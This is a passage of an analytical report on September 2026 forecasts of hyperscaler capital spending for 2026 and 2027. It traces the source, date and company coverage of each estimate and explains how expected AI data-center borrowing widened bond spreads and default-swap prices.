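# Comparing the September 2026 estimates of Big Tech capital spending in 2026 and 2027

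## Why capital spending forecasts mattered to bond buyers in September 2026

Capital expenditure (capex) is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and power equipment. In 2026 the largest American technology companies spent heavily on data centers for artificial intelligence and sold record amounts of bonds to help pay for them. By September, bond investors wanted to know how much the companies would spend in the rest of 2026 and in 2027, because the companies were likely to sell more bonds to cover any spending beyond their own cash. Banks, analysts and news organizations published estimates that differed by as much as $100 billion for 2026 alone.

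### The terms behind the estimates

Most of the estimates concern hyperscalers, the companies that build and run data centers on the largest scale. A hyperscaler can spend more than $100 billion in a year, while a local operator might put $1 billion into a single site. The hyperscalers usually counted are Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, though some totals leave Oracle out.

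Suppose a hyperscaler pays $120 billion in a year for buildings, chips and transformers, and $5 billion for the electricity to run them. Only the $120 billion counts as capex, because electricity is a running cost. After wages, electricity, taxes and other running costs, the company has $100 billion left to spend, which is its operating cash flow. Its free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex, which comes to negative $20 billion. The company has to get the missing $20 billion from savings, new shares or lenders.

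Nobody knows the $120 billion figure until the year is over. The company may publish its own forecast, called guidance, of, for example, $110–130 billion. Bank analysts make forecasts too, and a data firm such as Bloomberg averages them to get what investors call the consensus. If three analysts expect $115 billion, $120 billion and $131 billion, the consensus is $122 billion.

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The buyer of a $1,000 bond with a 5% coupon receives $50 a year and gets the $1,000 back when the bond matures. Rating agencies grade how likely repayment is. Bonds graded AAA, AA, A or BBB are investment grade, and those graded BB or below are not. The spread is the extra yield a company's bond pays over a US Treasury bond of the same maturity. If the ten-year Treasury yields 4.2% and the company's ten-year bond yields 5.0%, the spread is 0.8 percentage points, or 80 basis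 points (hundredths of a percentage point). A spread widens when investors demand more extra yield and tightens when they accept less.

### From next year's capex to today's bond price

If the consensus forecast for the imaginary company's capex next year rises from $122 billion to $150 billion, while the forecast for its operating cash flow stays at $110 billion, the expected shortfall grows from $12 billion to $40 billion. Bond buyers can then expect up to $28 billion of additional bonds, and the company will probably have to offer a higher yield to sell them all. Once it does, its older bonds, which have lower coupons, fall in price until their yields match those of the new bonds. Traders who expect this sell early, so the price drops well before the company issues the new bonds.

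The loss is larger on bonds with longer to run. If the spread widens by 20 basis points, a ten-year bond with a 5% coupon and a price of $1,000 loses about $15, and a thirty-year bond loses about $30. AI borrowing is more exposed than most because 20- and 30-year bonds are common in it, according to *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*, a 22 September article in Chief Investment Officer, a trade magazine for institutional investors. The bond manager PIMCO therefore advises that spreads should reflect a sector's supply outlook as well as today's risk.

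Portfolio limits can also raise the yields that companies must offer. In *How Diversified Is Your Portfolio, Really?* (2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, an investment firm that manages credit funds, put hyperscalers' weight in the index of US investment-grade bonds at 2.7% in July 2025 and 4.8% in August 2026. He estimated that it could approach 10% by 2030. Many institutions cap what they will lend to any one company. A fund that has reached its cap on Meta cannot buy another Meta bond, however much it trusts the company, so Meta must offer a higher yield to attract other buyers.

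Higher yields may do little to slow the borrowing. John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, told the publication Chief Investment Officer that companies expecting AI investments to return 30% to 50% might not care about paying another 50 or 100 basis points. He saw that as a reason for investors to expect better terms later, even if they already think the bonds are a good deal.

### The bond market in August and September

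The bond market showed signs of strain before August. SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds in June, Amazon sold $25 billion in early July, and the chipmaker Nvidia sold the same amount. All three issues weakened after sale, according to 李's *AI债务狂潮遭遇“消化不良”，华尔街开始重新审视科技巨头发债热潮*, an account of Bloomberg's data on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Normally the spreads on about two thirds of new US investment-grade bonds tighten within days, but Amazon's ten-year spread widened by as much as 7 basis points and Nvidia's by about 5. A widening of 7 basis points lowers the price by only about half a percent, but a buyer who lost money in the first week after one sale will want a better yield at the next.

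Demand at the bond sales had also weakened. Apollo (2026) measured it with the cover ratio, the dollars of investor orders for each dollar of bonds on sale. For hyperscalers, the ratio fell from nearly 5 in February to below 2 in July.

Alphabet sold bonds in August and had to offer a large concession, meaning extra yield above what its existing bonds paid. 李 wrote that Alphabet also told investors this would be its last US bond sale of 2026. That promise makes sense only if fear of further supply was depressing the price. In a $12.5 billion BlackRock financing of a Meta data center, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley gave more of the bonds to pension funds and insurers and fewer to short-term traders. The spread tightened after the sale, though BlackRock had paid for that with a higher concession. Another $50–60 billion of bonds was due after Labor Day, in early September.

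By then, buyers were treating AI borrowers differently from other highly rated companies, as Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported on 22 September. Spreads on AI-related issuers were around 115 basis points according to Goldman Sachs, against 78 for the whole investment-grade market in ICE BofA's index. On a $25 billion bond sale, that difference of 37 basis points adds about $92 million a year in interest. The insurance broker Aon, which borrowed $13.5 billion that month for an acquisition, drew $65 billion of orders. This was 4.8 times the amount on sale, about the same ratio as the hyperscalers had drawn in February, and the strong demand tightened the pricing of Aon's 30-year bonds by 35 basis points.

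The 37-basis-point gap is a rough measure. The two averages come from different firms, and some of the gap may reflect the long maturities of AI debt, since longer bonds usually carry wider spreads. But on ratings alone, the largest AI borrowers should pay less than the average, because the broad market contains many companies with weaker ratings than Alphabet's or Amazon's. Russell Brownback of BlackRock told Reuters that some deals amounted to double-A borrowers paying close to triple-B spreads.

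The price of insuring hyperscaler debt also rose. The buyer of a credit default swap (CDS) pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if a named borrower defaults. Traders quote the fee in basis points of the sum insured. According to S&P Global (2026), five years of cover on $10 million of one heavily indebted company's bonds cost roughly $164,000 a year in February, or 164 basis points. In late July, Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) interpreted a rise in the price of insuring Oracle's debt as a hint that at least some investors were thinking harder about the risks of the AI build-out.

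Hyperscalers' debt also cost more to insure against default than that of other highly rated borrowers. The Japanese bank MUFG (2026) showed hyperscaler cover at 76 basis points in mid-July, against 57 for an index of investment-grade companies. According to Apollo, cover on hyperscalers and banks cost nearly the same in October 2025, but by mid-September 2026 hyperscaler cover cost about 60 basis points more, while bank cover had stayed near 40 (鲍, *Apollo警告：云计算巨头信用风险悄然攀升*, also on Wallstreetcn). That implies about 100 basis points for hyperscalers. MUFG and Apollo may have averaged different companies, so the rise from 76 to 100 is only a rough guide to the pace. The cost kept rising into the autumn. On 15 October, DiMauro (2026) reported in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* that investors were buying up cover on the more indebted companies, including Oracle and the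 data-center operator CoreWeave.

A price of 100 basis points, or 1% a year, still implies a fairly low risk of default. If bondholders expected to recover 40% of their money in a default, that price would match a default risk of about 1.7% a year (1% divided by the 60% they would lose). This figure overstates the risk, because sellers of cover also want a profit for bearing it.

### Why the spreads widened

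Slok attributed the rise to the companies' finances. "What the market is repricing is hyperscaler credit fundamentals," Slok wrote on 16 September (CNBC, quoted in Mark, 2026, *Hyperscaler debt signals warning sign, Apollo cautions*). By fundamentals, Slok meant rising debt, negative free cash flow and an uncertain payback on equipment that loses value over time.

Apollo's *Hyperscaler CDS Widening Is Not a Dealer Inventory Story* argues that hedging by dealers does not explain the rising price of default cover on hyperscalers. Dealers are the banks that buy new bonds from a company and sell them to investors. They may buy default cover on the bonds while they hold them, so a month of heavy issuance can push up the price of cover even if no one thinks worse of the company. Slok argued that the banking industry issues more investment-grade bonds than any other. If dealers' hedging were the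 cause, cover on banks should also have become more expensive, but its price had hardly moved.

*Hyperscaler credit*, a research note from the custody bank BNY, also supports this part of the case. It found that dealers were net short of corporate bonds, meaning they had sold more than they owned, so they had little inventory to insure. But banks and institutional investors also buy cover, and MUFG noted that they increasingly used default swaps to hedge their direct and indirect exposure to hyperscalers. A bank that has lent to a data-center project can buy cover on the parent company to stay within its exposure limits, which raises the price of cover on the hyperscaler but not on banks. Slok's comparison shows that the pressure was specific to hyperscalers, but not whether it came from this kind of hedging or from doubts about repayment.

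Many bond buyers said they had no such doubt. Portfolio managers told Reuters that they were not worried about defaults, but demanded more compensation because the borrowing was so large and unpredictable. Matt Brill, head of investment-grade credit at Invesco, called the borrowing "too much of a good thing" in Chief Investment Officer. The same article cited Ally Betancourt of J.P. Morgan Private Bank, who wrote in a research note that worries about credit quality might be overblown, since much of the debt came from investment-grade companies with low leverage and rising earnings. Both sides have a financial interest, since Apollo invests in corporate credit and JPMorgan helps to sell hyperscaler bonds.

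Observers disagreed about how far the trouble reached beyond Oracle. On 3 August, Advisor Perspectives' *Is There Really Carnage in Hyperscaler Credit?* (2026) compared the companies' spreads with an index of AA-rated bonds. It found that spreads at the other four companies had been roughly flat and had stayed at or below the index since the start of 2025. But Lon Erickson of Thornburg Investment Management told Reuters in September that Meta's and Alphabet's bonds had consistently traded at wider spreads than those of similarly rated companies. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Poor bond sales in August may explain part of the difference, and so may the choice of bonds, since an average of all a company's outstanding bonds gives weight to older, shorter-dated ones. Erickson attributed the wider spreads to supply, because investors expected the companies to keep issuing bonds as their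 capex grew.

On balance, the September evidence fits the supply explanation better for the cash-rich companies and Slok's explanation better for Oracle. Alphabet's promise to stop selling bonds for the year is hard to explain if buyers feared for its solvency. But the two explanations overlap more than the quotations suggest, because every bond that adds to supply also adds to the borrower's debt. Buyers have to rely on forecasts to judge whether that debt will stay small relative to the companies' income. Apollo's *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* argued that the whole case for hyperscaler bonds depended on the consensus forecast that operating cash flow would rise from $600 billion to $2 trillion. If cash flow grows more slowly and capex does not slow with it, debt will grow relative to income and the supply problem will become a credit problem.

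A bond buyer therefore needed a capex figure under either explanation, to estimate how many bonds were coming or how much debt the companies would carry. Nick Elfner of Breckinridge Capital Advisors told Reuters that investors can plan for large borrowing programs when management gives clear guidance, but ask for more compensation when an unexpected sale comes a few months after the last one. Bankers had made planning harder by leaving the biggest technology deals out of their weekly issuance forecasts, according to 李. Credit strategists were still complaining about poorly signalled, multi-year borrowing in October, when *AI bond deluge tests credit market’s appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reported on the strain in investors' portfolios.

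These buyers had three different published estimates. One put the capex of five companies, including Oracle, at about $800 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. The Indian broadcaster NDTV gave $720–760 billion in 2026 for four companies, without Oracle. JPMorgan gave $697 billion for 2026, a total that means little without knowing which companies it includes. The highest and lowest figures for 2026 differ by about $103 billion, equivalent to four more bond sales the size of Amazon's in July if the companies borrowed all of it.

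## Find the source and date of each figure

Before comparing the $800 billion, $720–760 billion and $697 billion figures, a reader needs to know who produced each one and when, which companies and year it covers, and whether it is guidance, consensus or one firm's forecast. These three types can differ widely even when they cover the same companies and are published in the same week.

### Guidance, consensus and forecast in one week of February

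Estimates from the second week of February 2026 can be compared directly for the five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which had recently set out their spending plans. Patience (2026), in *AI Capex 2026*, added up those plans and got $660–690 billion for the year. LPL Financial's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* put the Bloomberg consensus on 10 February at a little over $600 billion. On 9 February, the credit research firm CreditSights forecast about $750 billion, which Chalfin and Pugh (2026), in *Tech*, presented as a large upward revision.

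The sum of guidance adds up what the companies have announced, so it includes any caution they built in. A consensus can lag behind the news, because each analyst's old number stays in the average until the analyst replaces it. A single firm's estimate can be higher than either. CreditSights' estimates for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had already been well above consensus, but the three companies' guidance still exceeded them.

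CreditSights' February forecast came closest to the later consensus. By 31 July the Bloomberg consensus for the same five companies had reached $777 billion, $27 billion above that forecast and at least $87 billion above the sum of the companies' February guidance. The companies had raised their plans in the meantime. Meta, for example, went from $115–135 billion in February to $125–145 billion in the spring. A sum of company guidance tends to be too low when companies keep raising it during the year.

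Writers often don't say whether a figure is actual spending, company guidance or a consensus forecast. Patience described the companies as having "committed" to the spending, though guidance is not binding. Chase's *Top Market Takeaways*, a newsletter from JPMorgan's consumer and wealth business, reported on 7 August that hyperscalers "have obliged" with nearly $791 billion in 2026. That figure was the Bloomberg consensus for the five companies on 3 August, with almost five months of the year left. The text description of Vanguard's chart *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the $777 billion for 2026 as actual spending, but Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*, which reprinted the chart, labelled every year from 2026 onward as consensus.

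### The $800 billion and the $1.2 trillion

The $1.2 trillion figure is Goldman Sachs's forecast of the five companies' spending in 2027. Bloomberg reported it on 25 September, citing a note by a team under the strategist Ryan Hammond. The consensus at the time was $1.1 trillion. The Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية ran Bloomberg's story in Arabic as *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026).

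The $800 billion for 2026 comes from the same story. Bloomberg reported that the five companies were on course to spend that much on AI capacity this year, but did not attribute the figure to Goldman or any other forecaster. The same sentence appears in 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese version, and in البيان's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026), an agency version from the United Arab Emirates. All three count as one source because they carry the same story.

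Goldman's growth rates can help check whether the two figures belong together. Hammond's team expected capex to grow by 54% in 2027 and by another 12% in 2028, to $1.4 trillion. If 2026 spending is $800 billion, those rates give $1.23 trillion in 2027 and $1.38 trillion in 2028, which round to the published $1.2 trillion and $1.4 trillion. July's consensus of $777 billion gives $1.20 trillion and $1.34 trillion, and the latter would round to $1.3 trillion. Goldman's figure for 2026 was therefore probably a little above the July consensus and close to $800 billion. The reporter may have taken the number from the note without crediting it, or rounded up a consensus that already stood at $791 billion in early August. The difference is small for a bond buyer, and the two figures can be used together as long as only the $1.2 trillion is attributed to Goldman.

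Goldman's $1.2 trillion forecast for 2027 was a revision. On 12 June, the same team had a base case of $1.1 trillion and a high case of $1.4 trillion, against a consensus of $920 billion, as 龙 reported in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*. Over the next fifteen weeks, Goldman raised its forecast by $100 billion and the consensus rose by $180 billion, so the gap between them narrowed from $180 billion to $100 billion. Comparing Goldman's September forecast with the June consensus would give a gap of $280 billion, of which $180 billion is the rise in the consensus since June.

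### NDTV's $720–760 billion

NDTV's original article has not been found, so its exact date and source are unknown. The best clue to the source is that NDTV's figure is a range. Analysts usually publish a single figure, while companies often publish ranges. Adding the low ends and the high ends of several companies' guidance produces a range like NDTV's.

The width of NDTV's range, $40 billion, fits this explanation fairly well. Meta's spring guidance was a range $20 billion wide and Alphabet's February guidance was a range $10 billion wide, while Amazon gave a single figure of $200 billion in February. Together, these account for $30 billion of the width. Rounding, or a range for Microsoft, could explain the other $10 billion.

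*Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026), published on the technology site Tom's Hardware on 31 July, put expected 2026 spending at $745 billion, close to the middle of NDTV's range. The article covered Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the same four companies that NDTV counted. NDTV's total was therefore probably in line with what others were publishing after the summer results, but the article does not show where NDTV got it.

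The investment bank Jefferies was another possible source, because Indian outlets followed its research on AI spending. Free Press Journal's *US Tech Giants’ AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge*, for instance, reported an inflation warning from Jefferies strategist Christopher Wood. But *AI Investment Boom Faces Rising Credit Risks* (2026), published by the Indian news agency ANI on 24 July, reported that Jefferies expected the four companies to spend $695 billion in 2026 and $870 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is below the bottom of NDTV's range. Alphabet had raised its 2026 guidance by $15 billion by 24 July, but Amazon, Meta and Microsoft usually report in the last days of the month. NDTV's range may be higher because it includes their later updates.

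The range is therefore probably a sum of company guidance from August or September. NDTV also gave a growth rate of 77%, but that rate depends on its figure for 2025 and is not enough to identify the source.

### JPMorgan's $697 billion

The $697 billion figure circulated with the remark that it was "up $173 billion since January", which implies a January estimate of $524 billion and a rise of 33%. No JPMorgan document with either estimate has surfaced. The closest match is in *Data center capital investment projected to reach nearly $700 billion this year* (2026), which CoStar News, a property news service, published on 10 August. CoStar attributed its figure to a new JPMorgan report and described it as investment in US data center networks by technology firms and their financial partners.

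CoStar's story may be based on a report that JPMorgan's credit strategists published three days earlier, on Friday 7 August, since both concern the growth of data center financing. Erica Spear and colleagues expected the technology, media and telecom sector to issue $540 billion of bonds in 2026, up from an earlier forecast of $450 billion, according to 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026). They also expected about $85 billion of financing for data center projects and identified seven further investment-grade deals.

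The $697 billion and CoStar's "nearly $700 billion" appear to be the same estimate, since they come from the same bank, are about the same size and probably date from the same time. However, the estimate is described as investment in US data centers, which excludes what Amazon spends on warehouses or what Google builds in Finland. It also includes money from the firms' financial partners, which might never appear in the firms' own capex. The total could therefore be larger or smaller than the firms' own capex, and comparing it with the $800 billion would mean little.

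CoStar may also have loosely described an ordinary hyperscaler total for readers interested in property. News outlets had described a JPMorgan figure inconsistently before. On 16 June a JPMorgan team including the strategist Tarek Hamid raised a long-run estimate from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. 金融界's *摩根大通预计到2030年 AI基础设施建设总花费将达5.5万亿美元* (2026) describes the estimate as what operators of hyperscale AI data centers will spend by 2030. Estrada's *What bubble?* (2026), in Fortune, describes it as total global AI-related capex. Those are different quantities, so at least one description must be inexact.

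The January figure also suggests an ordinary hyperscaler total. Goldman Sachs put the consensus for hyperscalers' 2026 capex at $527 billion after the third-quarter results of 2025, within $3 billion of JPMorgan's implied $524 billion. An estimate of US data center investment by companies and their partners would match that consensus so closely only by coincidence. But figures in this range do sometimes coincide. Jefferies' $695 billion is within $2 billion of JPMorgan's $697 billion, even though the two figures come from different banks.

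On this evidence, the two JPMorgan figures are probably one estimate, and it is unclear which companies it covers. The safest wording is "a JPMorgan estimate of about $700 billion, coverage unclear", because a list of four or five companies might include some that JPMorgan may not have counted.

Different parts of JPMorgan published different totals, so the bank's name alone does not identify a figure's source. Its research arm expected hyperscalers to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Estrada's June report. Chase used the $791 billion consensus in the same week as the credit strategists' August report. In April, Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, told shareholders that five hyperscalers would increase AI-driven spending from $450 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026, according to an article on the trading platform Webull. The article lists Apple as the fifth company, possibly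 by mistake, since CreditSights' forecast implies the same $450 billion for 2025 with Oracle in Apple's place. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at the bank's fund management arm, spoke of six hyperscalers in an interview on 1 September, reported in 金融界's *AI基建“烧钱”或达5.5万亿美元 小摩：债市有能力消化发债潮、科技巨头仍可加杠杆* (2026).

The table gives the source and date of the three headline estimates and of the figures most useful for checking them. For a consensus estimate, the date is that of the data, which can be weeks before publication.

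| Figure | Year | Who produced it | Date | Companies | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | 2026 | Bloomberg's reporter, no forecaster named (الاقتصادية) | 25 September 2026 | Five companies | Unclear; fits Goldman's forecast |
| $1.2 trillion | 2027 | Goldman Sachs, Hammond's team (الاقتصادية) | Reported 25 September 2026 | Five companies | Bank's forecast |
| $720–760 billion | 2026 | NDTV; original untraced | September 2026, exact day unknown | Four companies | Probably summed guidance |
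| $697 billion | 2026 | JPMorgan; original untraced | Probably early August 2026 | Unknown | Bank's forecast |
| Nearly $700 billion | 2026 | JPMorgan (CoStar News) | Reported 10 August 2026 | Technology firms and financial partners, US data centers | Bank's forecast |
| $791 billion | 2026 | Bloomberg (Chase) | 3 August 2026 | Five companies | Consensus |
| $777 billion | 2026 | Bloomberg (Chief Investment Officer) | 31 July 2026 | Five companies | Consensus |
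| $695 billion | 2026 | Jefferies, reported by ANI | Reported 24 July 2026 | Four companies | Bank's estimate |
| $650 billion | 2026 | JPMorgan (Estrada) | June 2026 | Hyperscalers, not named | Bank's forecast |
| About $750 billion | 2026 | CreditSights (Chalfin and Pugh) | 9 February 2026 | Five companies | Research firm's forecast |

### How the date alone moves an estimate

CreditSights' estimates show the effect of time most clearly. Chalfin and Pugh give three successive estimates of capital spending by the top five hyperscalers. The firm's estimate was about $600 billion in November 2025, $620 billion in January 2026, and about $750 billion in early February, after the fourth-quarter results. The last increase, of $130 billion or 21% in about a month, was larger than the $103 billion gap between the highest and lowest of the three headline estimates in September.

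JPMorgan's sequence looks similar, but its three figures may not measure the same thing, and a comparison with the consensus gives reason for doubt. The figures are $524 billion in January, $650 billion in June and $697 billion by about August. If they are comparable, the estimate rose by 24% and then by 7%, with the first increase spanning two rounds of quarterly results and the second at most one.

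In January JPMorgan's estimate was almost level with the latest consensus. Goldman's June note gives the 2027 consensus as $920 billion, up 22%, which implies about $754 billion for 2026. JPMorgan's 2026 estimate in June was $650 billion, about $100 billion lower, but its 2027 estimate was more than $1.1 trillion, about $180 billion above consensus. JPMorgan could have expected low spending in 2026 and a very large increase in 2027, but it is more likely that its 2026 figure was out of date or covered fewer companies. By August, its 2026 estimate of $697 billion was still $80–94 billion below the consensus for the five companies. Timing can explain a gap between two figures from the same month only if one was already old when it appeared.

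The consensus rose by half in about nine months, from $527 billion after the third-quarter results of 2025 to $791 billion in early August, assuming that Goldman's earlier figure covered the same group. The market research firm TrendForce also raised its forecast, for a wider group of nine companies that adds ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to the usual five. Evertiq's *AI boom pushes hyperscaler CapEx towards USD 830 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that in May TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2026 from 61% to 79%, which would bring spending to about $830 billion. On the same 2025 base, its previous forecast would have been about $747 billion.

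Raised guidance caused much of this movement. CreditSights attributed its February revision to Alphabet's guidance of $175–185 billion, Amazon's $200 billion and Meta's range. The companies raised their plans as orders for cloud computing grew. *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's backlog of unfilled orders was above $460 billion by the end of April. Amazon's cloud business was growing at 28% a year. Microsoft told investors in the summer that demand still exceeded its capacity.

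JPMorgan's reasons for changing its 2026 figure are less clear. Estrada attributed the June increase in the bank's long-run total to greater capacity expansion and a shift in financing, but that total runs to 2030 and could have risen without any change to the 2026 figure.

Higher prices also contributed. When Meta raised its guidance in the spring, it cited more expensive components and higher data center costs. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* quotes a Microsoft statement reporting $41 billion of capex for the second quarter of 2026, including the effect of higher component prices. About two thirds went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. Memory chips probably account for part of the price increase, since Hammond's team listed a shortage of them among the possible limits on further spending.

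Suppose a company plans to spend $100 billion, including $20 billion on memory, and the price of memory rises by half. The same servers now cost $110 billion, so capex rises by 10% but the company has no more computing power to sell. Its lenders have to provide more money for the same expected revenue, which is worse for bondholders than an increase caused by new orders. The published totals do not show how much of an increase comes from higher prices and how much from new orders.

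Old estimates also stay in circulation long after forecasters have replaced them. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) was a reasonable summary of current forecasts in December 2025. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026), posted on the engineering society's blog in June 2026, included a table generated by the AI search tool Perplexity. The table put the top five hyperscalers' 2026 capex at about $602 billion and listed the source as CreditSights, November 2025, but CreditSights had raised its estimate to $750 billion four months before the post. Because the table showed the estimate's date, a careful reader could catch the problem.

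A recently published article can also contain an old figure. Chief Investment Officer published its consensus chart on 24 September, one day before Bloomberg's story with the $800 billion figure. The chart's $777 billion dated from 31 July, and the consensus rose by $14 billion within the next three days, probably because analysts were updating their forecasts after the latest results. Anyone comparing the two articles by publication date would see a $23 billion difference between figures that appear to be only a day apart.

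The same $23 billion roughly measures how much the date affects September's headline estimates. If the $800 billion reflects the market's view in late September, expectations for the five companies had risen by only $9–23 billion since around the start of August. That would leave unexplained at least $80 billion of the $103 billion gap between Bloomberg's $800 billion and JPMorgan's $697 billion. The date could explain more of the gap if JPMorgan compiled its total before the July results, as Jefferies seems to have done. A simpler explanation for NDTV's range is that it leaves out Oracle.

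## Put the 2026 figures on the same companies

Leaving out Oracle lowers a 2026 total by roughly $50 billion, which is most of the difference between NDTV's $720–760 billion and Bloomberg's $800 billion. In September, guidance from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft added up to $720–745 billion, or about $770–795 billion with Oracle. JPMorgan's $697 billion is below both ranges, but it fits those four companies' guidance from before July.

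### The four companies' guidance in September

The four companies update their guidance when they report quarterly results, so the figures current in September dated from late July. Amazon made the largest change. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the 2026 plan from $200 billion to $220 billion on 30 July, compared with $128 billion spent in 2025, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon to boost spending on AI and other technology by $20 billion*.

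Jassy said the main reason was the higher cost of memory chips, as Fortune (2026) also reported. In an August research note, S&P Global (2026) instead attributed the increase mainly to continued investment in AI infrastructure. The two explanations are compatible, since the memory goes into AI servers. But if Jassy's is right, much of the extra $20 billion buys no additional computing power.

Alphabet raised its range to $195–205 billion in July, from the $180–190 billion given in S&P Global's May note. Meta raised the bottom of its range from $125 billion to $130 billion and kept the top at $145 billion (Meta, 2026).

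In April, Microsoft told investors to expect $190 billion in capex, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In July, it lowered the figure to about $175 billion because of an accounting change. Microsoft now assumes that its data centers will last 25 years instead of 15, so more of its future leases will fall into a category that it excludes from capex. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said that the company's investment plans for 2026 were otherwise unchanged.

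The table shows the guidance in billions of dollars at three dates.

| Company | Spring 2026 | September 2026 | End of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Sum of low ends | 695 | 720 | 720 |
| Sum of high ends | 725 | 745 | 740 |
| Midpoint | 710 | 732.5 | 730 |

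The July updates raised the low end of the total by $25 billion and the high end by $20 billion. These increases understate the rise in planned spending because Microsoft changed its accounting. Without that change, the September total would have been $735–760 billion, $35–40 billion above the spring total.

The sums also make the outlook seem more certain than it was. Only Alphabet and Meta gave ranges, so the $25 billion gap between the September low and high totals reflects uncertainty about those two companies alone. Amazon and Microsoft each gave a single approximate figure, which doesn't widen the range, even though Amazon's figure had just changed by $20 billion in one quarter.

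### How NDTV's range and the $745 billion fit

The $745 billion that Morales reported on 31 July is exactly the sum of the high ends of the four companies' ranges. Amazon had released the last of the updates the evening before, so Morales could have used all of them. The figure is best read as "up to $745 billion". Treating it as equivalent to a consensus forecast overstates the companies' expected spending by about $12 billion.

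NDTV's range of $720–760 billion starts at the same figure as the September guidance but ends $15 billion higher. Microsoft's accounting change lowered its figure by the same amount, from about $190 billion to about $175 billion, and Quartz (2026) gave both figures in its report on the July results. A writer who treated them as a range of $175–190 billion would get NDTV's total.

This explains the width of NDTV's range better than the spring guidance does. Alphabet's range is $10 billion wide, Meta's July range is $15 billion wide, and the two Microsoft figures are $15 billion apart. Together these equal the $40 billion width of NDTV's range. This also dates NDTV's calculation to after 30 July, because the sum works only with Amazon's $220 billion. NDTV's company breakdown is not known, so this explanation is an inference, but the totals match exactly at both ends of the range.

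On this reading, NDTV's and Morales's high-end estimates for the four companies differ only because the two sources count Microsoft's leases differently.

### What changed in October

By the end of October, the four companies' guidance totaled $720–740 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet had not changed their guidance. Meta had raised the bottom of its range to $135 billion, as EconoTimes' *Meta’s $74.5 Billion Fourth-Quarter Revenue Midpoint Exceeds Analysts’ Average* (2026) reported on 22 October, and Microsoft had cut its figure to about $170 billion.

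Meta's change narrowed the range. Because Microsoft gives a single figure, its $5 billion cut lowered both ends of the total equally. Meta's increase then brought the low end back to $720 billion, but the high end stayed $5 billion lower than in September.

Compared with NDTV's range, the high end falls by $20 billion, from $760 billion to $740 billion. The whole drop comes from Microsoft, with $15 billion due to the accounting change and $5 billion to the October cut. Microsoft told investors in October that other companies had delivered computing capacity to it late and that it now expected the delayed deliveries in the first half of 2027. The $5 billion therefore moves into the 2027 total, so a forecaster who lowers the 2026 estimate should consider raising the one for 2027.

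Spending in the first nine months gives some idea of where in the range the year's total will fall. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter and would need to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth to meet its plan, 23% to 42% more than in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

Meta was further from its full-year range. It spent about $51 billion in the first half and $34.9 billion in the third quarter, so it needed to spend $49–59 billion in the fourth, an increase of 41% to 70%. Its capex had risen by 57% between the first and second quarters, but reaching the top of its range would require an even larger increase, at a time when Microsoft was reporting late deliveries. The lower half of the $720–740 billion range therefore looks more likely.

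Until July, the main risk in adding up the companies' guidance was that they would raise it again. By late October, the larger risk was that they would not manage to spend the money by year-end.

### Adding Oracle

Oracle is much smaller than the other four, but its spending is large enough to explain a gap of this size. In December 2025 it told investors to expect about $50 billion of capex in its fiscal year ending in May 2026. Seven months of calendar 2026 fall in the following fiscal year, so $50 billion is a rough figure for the calendar year and probably too low if Oracle's spending kept growing.

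Adding $50 billion for Oracle brings the September guidance for the five companies to $770–795 billion, with a midpoint of $782.5 billion. Adding the same amount to NDTV's range gives $770–810 billion, which includes Bloomberg's $800 billion and so resolves the apparent conflict between the two headline figures.

That still leaves $800 billion $17.5 billion above the midpoint of the guidance. Oracle may have planned to spend more than $50 billion, though it would have to spend $67.5 billion in calendar 2026 to bring the midpoint up to $800 billion. Or whoever produced the estimate may have kept Microsoft at $190 billion, which would put the midpoint at $797.5 billion. Rounding could also account for some of the difference. Any of these would be enough to make the $800 billion consistent with what the companies had announced.

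The same arithmetic shows why Patience's February total for five companies' plans, $660–690 billion, was so low. Subtracting Amazon's $200 billion, Alphabet's $175–185 billion and Meta's $115–135 billion leaves $170 billion for Microsoft and Oracle together. With Oracle at $50 billion, Microsoft would have been at about $120 billion, $70 billion less than it announced in April.

The five-company sum rose by $105–110 billion between February and September, and about half of that came from Microsoft. Some of Microsoft's increase may not reflect a change in its plans. If Microsoft had not yet given a figure for calendar 2026, the $120 billion would have been an outsider's projection from recent quarters.

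### The consensus for the five companies

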